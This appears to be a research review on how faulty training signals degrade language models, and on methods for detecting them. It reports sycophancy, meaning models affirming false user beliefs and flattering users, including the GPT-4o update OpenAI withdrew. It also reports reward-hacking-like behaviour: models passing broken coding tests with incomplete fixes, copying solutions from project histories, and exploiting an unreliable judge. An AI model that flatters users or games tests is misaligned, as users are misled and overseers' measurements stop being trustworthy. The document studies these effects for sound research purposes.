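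The reading results are therefore evidence about training with a judge who cannot check the answer, but only weak evidence about RLHF in general. The corrected run had no human evaluators, so it cannot show whether people would have accepted more of the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

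### How training multiplies a judge's mistakes

A judge can do this kind of damage even if it is seldom wrong. Suppose that one in ten of a model's answers contains a fabricated quotation, and that a reward model always ranks these answers above answers without one but makes no other mistakes. On random pairs of answers, the reward model would be 82% accurate, because only 18% of the pairs contain one answer of each kind. But when it picks the best of eight answers, it picks one with a fabricated quotation 57% of the time, and when it picks from 64, it does so 99.9% of the time.

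The judge stays the same, but selection changes which answers reach the user, so a developer has to measure the judge's error rate again on the trained model's answers, as Wen and colleagues did.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same process in reinforcement learning. If training maximises the reward r but includes a KL penalty, the ideal result is

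new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(βr)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that a model gives a certain kind of wrong answer 20% of the time, and that these answers all score one point higher than the others. They make up 40% of the model's answers at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If the model originally gave them only 0.1% of the time, they reach just 2% at β = 3. A model that already answers a question firmly and correctly is thus fairly well protected from a biased judge, while one that wavers is not.

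### From a preference for agreement to false answers

Sycophancy is a tendency to affirm what the user believes, even if it is false. In 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to human raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in a set of preference labels from Anthropic, and that training against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues add that raters still preferred agreement after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

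Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as on a public chat site. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, using separate raters would remove some of the bias, but not the bias caused by misconceptions that most people share.

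Shapira and colleagues also work out when a bias in preference labels carries over into the reward model. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average score when the average of

log(p / (1 − p))

is positive, where p is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A simple majority for agreement is not enough. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth pair, where the correction is excellent. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average is −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score. A few decisive judgments can outweigh many mild ones.

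To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

On the other 60–70%, the reward models scored correction higher than agreement on average, so selecting for reward should make the model more truthful there. A best-of-N test confirmed both predictions. As N grew, the model agreed with false beliefs more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the rest. Across all the questions, a model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned predecessor. Training with a reward model that is right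 on most questions can therefore still lead to false answers on a substantial minority.

The 30–40% figure does not describe ordinary conversations. The researchers inserted the false beliefs and told the model to agree or disagree, so its answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

### Errors that the reward model adds

A reward model can also add biases that its raters did not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. On 100 pairs for each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

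For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half of the time. One possible reason is that raters had slightly favored jargon in the training data, choosing the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response contained it. They may have preferred these responses for another reason, such as experts writing better answers and also using more technical terms. If so, a reward model that learns to reward the jargon itself will make mistakes that the raters would not have made.

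Flattery had a different pattern. The reward models and people both preferred flattering answers about half the time, but the language-model judges chose them about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with a language model could therefore make sycophancy worse. However, the test used questions that express opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so it measures a preference for flattery, not factual errors.

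### Students that exceed their teachers

A model can also become more accurate than the fallible supervisor that labeled its training data. Collin Burns and colleagues found this in 2023 when they fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and they called it weak-to-strong generalization. They tested only classification, where the model chooses from fixed labels.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, extended the test to written answers. They fine-tuned a small model (the teacher) on correct examples, had it answer new questions, and then fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on those answers, including the mistakes. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models ranged from Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B. In all four combinations of task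 and models, the student did better than its teacher on held-out questions, but clearly worse than the same student trained on correct answers.

A student can beat its teacher and still fall far short of the clean baseline, as happened here. If the teacher is weak enough, the student could beat it and still be less accurate than it was before training. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore shows that a student does not inherit all of its teacher's errors, but it does not show that training on those errors is harmless.

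Whether a student model corrects its teacher's errors depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern it can learn. If the teacher makes occasional arithmetic slips, no rule predicts which answers are wrong, and the correct method remains the best explanation of the data. A capable student may already know that method from pre-training, so the examples mostly show it what kind of answer to give. If the teacher instead always treats a 20% discount followed by a 10% discount as 30% off, the mistake is a simple rule that the student can learn as easily as the correct one.

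Repeated exposure to the training questions also matters, because the student may memorise them. Ye and colleagues warn that the student is likely to reproduce its teacher's mistakes on those questions, even if it does better on new ones. A developer who checks only the training questions could therefore miss the improvement.

Learning from a fallible verifier also differs from copying a fallible teacher. Plesner and colleagues used a small language model as the verifier, but the student wrote the programs itself, so it did not copy the verifier's programming mistakes. It could still learn to write the kinds of wrong program that the verifier accepted.

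### DPO with an unreliable judge

Ye and colleagues next tried to correct the copied mistakes with DPO. A second small model compared pairs of the student's answers, and the student trained on that model's choices for several rounds. The student's accuracy hardly improved and sometimes fell.

With a perfect judge, DPO improved the same student on the mathematics task, so the flawed starting point alone cannot explain the failure. The result depended on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. A weak penalty worked best with the perfect judge because it allowed large corrections, but with the unreliable judge it let the student exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy fell. A strong penalty prevented this but also kept the student close to the model that had copied its teacher's errors.

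This looks worse than Gao and colleagues' result, in which DPO tolerated many flipped labels. A plausible explanation is that their flips were random or fell mostly on close comparisons, while a small model may make the same mistake on every answer of a certain kind. The two experiments also used different tasks and measures, which could also account for the difference.

The simulated judge may have been unusually easy to mislead. It was trained to distinguish correct answers from poor ones written by partly trained versions of the small model, but then judged answers from a larger model, whose mistakes were probably different. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, and caution that methods with a separate reward model might behave differently.

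### Correcting the training answers instead

Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to improve the fine-tuning data. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the training questions and their current answers into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half, and have it answer the questions in the other half, which it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the current one.
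4. Replace current answers where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices the judge is most confident about.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pre-trained model on the revised dataset.

Splitting the data keeps a model from repeating answers it has memorised. Starting over in each round lets the final model differ greatly from the first fine-tuned model without building on that model's errors. The judge also has less influence than in DPO, because it only chooses between two finished answers and the model never trains directly to produce answers the judge prefers.

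The data improve only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose that 35% of the current answers and 38% of the new ones are right, independently of each other, and that there is no limit on replacements. If the judge picks the right answer in 60% of the pairs that contain exactly one, the share of right answers rises to 41%. If it does so in 40% of those pairs, the share falls to 32%. The method can work with a mediocre judge, but not with one that has a misconception that makes it wrong more often than right.

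Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations, but the gains were modest. For a 7-billion-parameter student with a 2-billion-parameter teacher, all the plotted mathematics scores were between about 35% and 39%. Scores spanned about 6 points for mathematics with the 70-billion-parameter student, and about 8 points for the other two tasks. Replacing answers without using the judge made performance worse, so even unreliable comparisons contained useful information.

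### Human supervisors in a hurry

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 general instructions. Others had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two responses. Some written answers were plainly wrong. For example, one worker who was asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest" described an unmapped forest. The fine-tuned model gave a correct definition, which a worker chose as the replacement.

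Over two rounds, label refinement again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. But the measure was GPT-4o's preference between responses, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges, including GPT-4o, favour longer answers more than people do. The workers' answers were short, so replacing them with longer ones from a model could raise the score even if the new answers were no more accurate.

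The workers may also have judged too accurately for this to be a hard test. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulation with flawed written answers and reliable comparisons, probably because everyday instructions are easy to judge even in a hurry. A harder test would have people compare solutions to competition mathematics problems or long programs, for which an answer key exists but a rater cannot easily tell which answer is right.

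## Errors found in real datasets and deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers either added the errors themselves or found them with an answer key. Most datasets that developers train on have no complete answer key, so an auditor has to decide which labels are wrong before counting them.

### Labels that an automatic tool flagged

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked five public preference datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool for flagging labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

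| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Labels checked | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares "estimated noise ratios" and describe the highest as severe corruption. If 47.77% of the SHP labels were random errors, then by Angluin and Laird's formula a learner would need about 500 times as much data as with clean labels. But a flag means only that a label differs from a model's prediction, and the prediction may be the one that is wrong.

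The form of the labels may explain much of the difference between datasets. In the three datasets with few flags, each response has its own score, which can be converted into a high or low label. HH-RLHF and SHP instead record which of two responses was preferred. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of labels in the table, so Pan and colleagues seem to have labeled one response in each pair as good and the other as bad.

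A good response can still lose to a better one, so even a judge who knows the quality of every response can't always tell which ones won without knowing what they competed against. If raters never made mistakes and the pairs were random, this judge's best guesses would still contradict a quarter of the labels. Cleanlab would flag fewer, because it ignores the less confident conflicts. If the two responses in each pair were of similar quality, the judge's guesses would be little better than chance. Wu estimated that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, about a third of the share that Cleanlab flagged.

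A small number of flags doesn't prove that the labels are accurate either, because a model trained on the labels will reproduce any misconception the raters share. To estimate the error rate from flags, reviewers would have to recheck random samples of both flagged and unflagged labels without seeing the original verdicts.

### Mistakes, missing preferences and disagreement

Many preference labels have no right answer to check against. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some of these labels do not record a preference at all. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and call these answers non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

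Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Most of the remaining cases looked like careless reading. These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment.

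In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. The paper also gives an overall inconsistency rate of 36%, but that figure is hard to interpret because in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points could be correct.

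The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so the unstable ratings did not cancel out. Consistent ratings are not necessarily accurate. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look both consistent and strict, which might explain part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

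Asking the same person twice can reveal that they have no stable preference, but it cannot settle a disagreement between people. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Their labels can then conflict even though both raters are honest and consistent, and neither is mistaken. A reward model that learns only the majority's view will serve the minority less well, but the resulting answers won't necessarily be less accurate.

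A rater who values reassurance might also sincerely prefer a comforting wrong answer about a symptom to a worrying correct one. An audit of preferences would pass this label because it correctly records what the rater prefers. But the label is wrong as a training signal for medical accuracy, and the same error will recur wherever raters find the truth unwelcome.

### Coding tests that reject right solutions

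Correctness seems easier to judge in programming, since automatic tests can check whether code works. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the code passes tests taken from the original programmers' fix. Three engineers vetted each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

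OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. In one case they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description, so a correct solution with any other function name failed.
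- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. Those problems are less likely to have tests that reject every correct solution, but some of their tests may accept wrong ones.

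OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable.

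Some of the SWE-Bench Pro tests had the opposite fault and checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. This helps explain how the best models passed broken tasks. They passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the models must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 on the agents' lower count.

Models may also pass hidden tests by using information that is not in the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model correctly recalled when the project had introduced a parameter that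 the tests required but the task description did not.

### Faulty tests as measures and as rewards

A faulty test distorts measured accuracy in a simple way. If the tests accept a share a of right solutions and a share b of wrong ones, then

measured score = b + J × true accuracy

where J = a − b is Youden's index. With a = 80% and b = 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 52%. If its true accuracy falls by 10 points, its score falls by only 7. This assumes that a and b stay the same, but they may change if training teaches the model to satisfy the tests' faults.

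When the same tests provide rewards, the model may learn nothing from a task whose tests reject every correct solution, because every attempt fails. If a few attempts pass because they happen to use a hidden function name, training reinforces guessing or remembering names. Training also makes incomplete fixes that pass more common. The tests usually stay the same throughout training, so these errors are more like the fixed mistakes in Zhu and Kang's answer keys than flips that change each time.

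If a developer trains and evaluates a model on tests with the same faults, its scores could rise while its true accuracy does not improve. OpenAI audited only benchmarks, so its figures do not measure how common such faults are in training tasks. Tests from a similar source would probably have similar faults, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. The database-query data that Zhu and Kang corrected show that real errors in training tasks can reduce accuracy.

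### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for which user approval had served as both a reward and a test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

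Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a correction scores one point higher than an agreeing answer on the main reward, but two points lower on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the correction's lead is

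(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

With w = 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If a second change has the same effect as adding another 0.2 to w, the correction falls behind by 0.2 points. Either change alone would leave the correction ahead, but together they make training reward the other answer.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive response from users and released the update. Such user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one measure, and the update had used the same feedback as a reward, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well.

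The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to introduce an optional trial phase for some updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term user satisfaction more weight. That change might reduce flattery that users grow tired of, but it would not catch pleasing answers that users never discover are false.

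Restoring the old version gave users more balanced responses, which is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy. The rollback does not show how much of the change came from the new reward, because OpenAI removed every part of the update at once. Neither post reports factual accuracy before and after the update. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model that validates users' doubts will probably also endorse more of their false beliefs, but applying that to this update is an inference.

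### Calibration before and after post-training

Models that have had only pre-training are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable even when accuracy improves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a standard reference on this effect of post-training.

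Newer studies mostly find the same problem, but how large it looks depends on the comparison. They often use expected calibration error. To calculate it, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) groups a model's answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A value of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

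*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data. The calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, with a similar pattern for DPO. The starting model was already badly calibrated because Qwen3 had gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment. Further reinforcement learning slightly reduced the error, because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence.

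Models can also be poorly calibrated before reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every starting model tested on mathematics had a calibration error above 0.3, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made the overconfidence worse. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) may explain the high starting values. According to the theory, a model trained to predict text will be calibrated if it can estimate from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons at length often cannot estimate this before working through the problem.

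Wrong feedback can cause some of this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct, which made the language models trained with them overconfident.

Even perfect rewards can damage calibration. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, the first of two options is right 60% of the time and the model cannot tell which questions are the exceptions. A calibrated model that samples the first option 60% of the time and the second 40% is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first option, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes it towards always giving the first option, which raises its accuracy by eight points but raises its implied confidence to 100%, far above its 60% accuracy.

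Scoring rules also contribute to poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty. Poor calibration in a deployed model is therefore only weak evidence of errors in its training signals.

### The machine-written share of the web

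Machine-written web pages may affect the text that future models learn from. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language pages collected by Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

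The share was over one third among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The two figures differ because a crawl includes many pages published before then. The higher figure is less certain. InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), a Greek news article on the study, reports that only about 10–15% of the pages in each sample had a detectable date after ChatGPT's release, and that these pages are not a random sample of the web.

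The detector makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain the trend. In early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 1% of .com pages. In the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. InfoCom reports that a second detector from the same company agreed with the first on 96% of the 62,370 pages checked, though detectors from one company could make the same mistakes.

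In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated from Internet Archive pages that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They found no significant link between this share and the rate of false statements. The correlation was −0.19, so if anything, false statements became slightly less common as the share rose. But with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation weaker than about 0.34 would not have been significant, so the study could have missed a small rise in false statements.

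They did find that AI-written pages resembled one another in meaning more than other pages did. This loss of variety could reduce what later models learn about rare cases, even if every page is accurate.

Neither study trained a language model on the pages it examined, so neither shows that machine-written web text has made a deployed model less accurate. The share of such text does not reliably predict its effect. Developers filter pages before training, and Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with about 30% rephrased text could speed up learning. In Wang and colleagues' theory, if humans wrote 65% of each new batch, the exponent that sets how fast simple estimates improve would not fall. But most new AI-written pages are probably not careful rephrasings of good sources, and nobody has weighted them by accuracy.

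### Why observation cannot establish the cause

If a new version of a deployed model answers medical questions less accurately than the old one, machine-written training text may not be the cause. The new version was probably trained on more of it, but the developer may also have changed the model's size, rewards and standing instructions. The final stage of Olmo 3.1 training, for example, lowered factual recall even though the rewards contained no deliberate errors. A larger model or better post-training could also raise accuracy enough to hide damage from bad text.

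To isolate the effect of machine-written pages, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with those pages and once with human text in their place. Deleting the pages instead would also reduce the amount of data. Replacing them with pages from before 2022 would remove recent facts, so the substitutes would need to match the originals in topic and date. The detector would still miss some machine-written pages and remove some human ones, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

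Such a comparison is expensive at full scale. Smaller models would cost less, but Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the result might not hold for a deployed model.

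## Methods that detect wrong signals and lost accuracy

A developer who suspects bad training signals has to find the wrong items in the data and, separately, check whether the model has become less accurate. Neither task replaces the other, because many random errors can barely affect a model, while a few hundred consistent errors on one topic can ruin its answers on that topic.

### Confident learning

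Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method behind Cleanlab, the tool that Pan and colleagues used to audit preference datasets. It needs labels from a fixed set of classes, such as "fox" and "dog", and works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all parts but one, have it predict the labels of the remaining part, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
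2. For each class, take the items with that label and average the probability that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each item to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable one. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
4. Count the items for every combination of given label and assigned class, then scale the counts to match the number of items with each given label.
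5. Flag the items whose label differs from their assigned class.

Suppose the thresholds are 60% for "fox" and 80% for "dog". The method flags a photo labelled "fox" if the model gives "dog" a probability of 85%. Suppose also that of 1,000 photos labelled "fox", 720 count as foxes, 80 count as dogs and 200 reach neither threshold. The method flags only the 80 photos, but they are 10% of the 800 that reached a threshold, so it estimates that 10% of all 1,000 "fox" labels are wrong. Separate thresholds help because a model may be overconfident about one class, and a single threshold would then assign too many items to that class.

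Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, after changing 20% of the training labels. It found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of its flags were right. Removing the flagged photos raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% when the errors were spread over all the classes. When 70% of the labels were wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. They also tested the method on ImageNet, a larger photo collection, without adding errors. People checked 500 flags and found a problem in 58%. Some of those problems came from photos of several objects or from overlapping classes, not from mistakes by the labeller.

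The method can overestimate or underestimate the share of wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it estimated 22.9% when 19.7% of the labels were wrong at random, and 4.1% on a set of human labels when the true rate was 5.2%.

The method's theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This assumption fails if, for example, most labellers call white Arctic foxes dogs. Every part of the data then contains the same mistake, so the model predicts "dog" for Arctic foxes outside its training data, and the method may flag the few correct labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that splitting the data does not prevent this, because the detector still learns from the corrupted labels.

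A model can learn to reproduce most of the label errors in a real dataset. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a standard benchmark and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong at the same rate as the rest, that model must reproduce at least 89% of their errors. A reviewer who checked only the labels the model disagreed with would find at most 11% of them. The benchmark's creators never published definitions of its categories, so some of these "errors" depend on the definitions that Larson and Leach wrote.

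### Estimating the reliability of raters

If several raters label the same items, a developer can estimate each rater's reliability without knowing the true answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which is a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer. The method can start by treating the majority label as true. It then estimates every rater's table, uses the tables to give reliable raters more weight in a new estimate of the true answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

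For three raters and yes-or-no questions, a simple version needs only the rates at which pairs of raters agree. Let s be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that s is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who tosses a coin. If the raters err independently, and equally often on both answers, then for raters i and j

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = sᵢ × sⱼ

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's s is √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo. If Ana says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of yes, assuming both answers are equally common, so the final label is yes. With these weights, 90% of the final labels are right, compared with 87.6% under majority voting.

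Now suppose that Ben and Cleo use the same flawed handbook. They always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Ana is still right 90% of the time, and she agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The formula now gives Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 100% and Ana 66%, so it ranks the most accurate rater last. If all three shared the handbook, they would never disagree, and the method would rate them all as perfect. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same point about vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, which is zero for any unanimous panel, even one that is wrong.

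Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem in nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the 72.0% for majority voting, although it did slightly better than majority voting on another task. The human majority is itself debatable for ambiguous sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Replacing some of the language models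 with another type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors across both kinds.

A developer can find errors that raters share by mixing in questions whose answers are known from an independent source, such as a laboratory test or an official register. The developer then checks the raters' answers against that source instead of against each other.

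### Ranking items by loss or influence

The simplest detector ranks training items by loss and sends those with the highest loss to a reviewer, because an item's loss is high when the model gives its label a low probability. But a model may memorise wrong labels by the end of training, which makes their loss low. The area-under-the-margin method, as *LEMoN* (2024) describes it, therefore averages each item's margin over all passes through the data. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If a wrong label has margins of −0.6, −0.2 and +0.3 over three passes, its average is still negative (−0.17), even though the model has learned the label by the third pass.

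An unusual item with a correct label can have the same low average margin as a mislabeled one, so automatic deletion can remove the examples a model needs to learn about rare cases. It also misses wrong labels that follow a simple rule, because the model learns them early and their margins are high.

Influence ranking instead estimates whether giving an item more weight would make the model worse on a small trusted set. The formula is

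influence = −(gradient of trusted-set loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the item's loss)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the item does harm. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to a reward model trained on 15,000 preference labels. They could not invert H directly for such a large model, so they used an approximation and compressed each item's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

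The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in another. Influence ranking was better at detecting the flipped labels than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors. The researchers also applied the method to the original labels, and people judged 47 of 100 flagged cases to be mislabelled.

This method can detect an error that most raters share, because the trusted set adds outside information. But it would miss an error that the trusted set doesn't cover, or one shared by the people who wrote the set. Min and colleagues knew which biases they were looking for, and built one trusted set of concise, helpful responses and another of 171 examples without sycophancy.

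### Finding mislabelled comparisons with a robust loss

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO that detects suspect preference labels without a trusted set. Ordinary DPO gives extra weight to pairs that contradict the model, including mislabelled ones. Hölder-DPO multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by q^γ, where q is the probability the model gives the recorded choice and γ is normally 2. At q = 0.05 the factor is 0.0025, so a label with a very low q has almost no effect. After training, a formula estimates the share of wrong labels, and the method flags that share of pairs, starting with the lowest q.

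In a test on film reviews, the method accurately estimated the share of flipped labels when that share was 20% or less. When 40% were flipped, it estimated only 24%. About 93% of the labels it flagged had been flipped, so it found about 55% of all flipped labels. Setting γ to 6 raised the estimate to 41%, and by the same calculation the method then found about 86% of the flipped labels. But a developer would have to know the true share to choose γ this way.

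On the unaltered Anthropic HH dataset, the method estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong, more than Wu's 10–15% but less than the share Cleanlab flagged. Removing the pairs with those labels raised GPT-4's ratings of the models under every training method tested. Fujisawa and colleagues found that in many of the removed pairs, both responses supplied information in answer to a harmful request, so flipping the label would not make it a good training signal.

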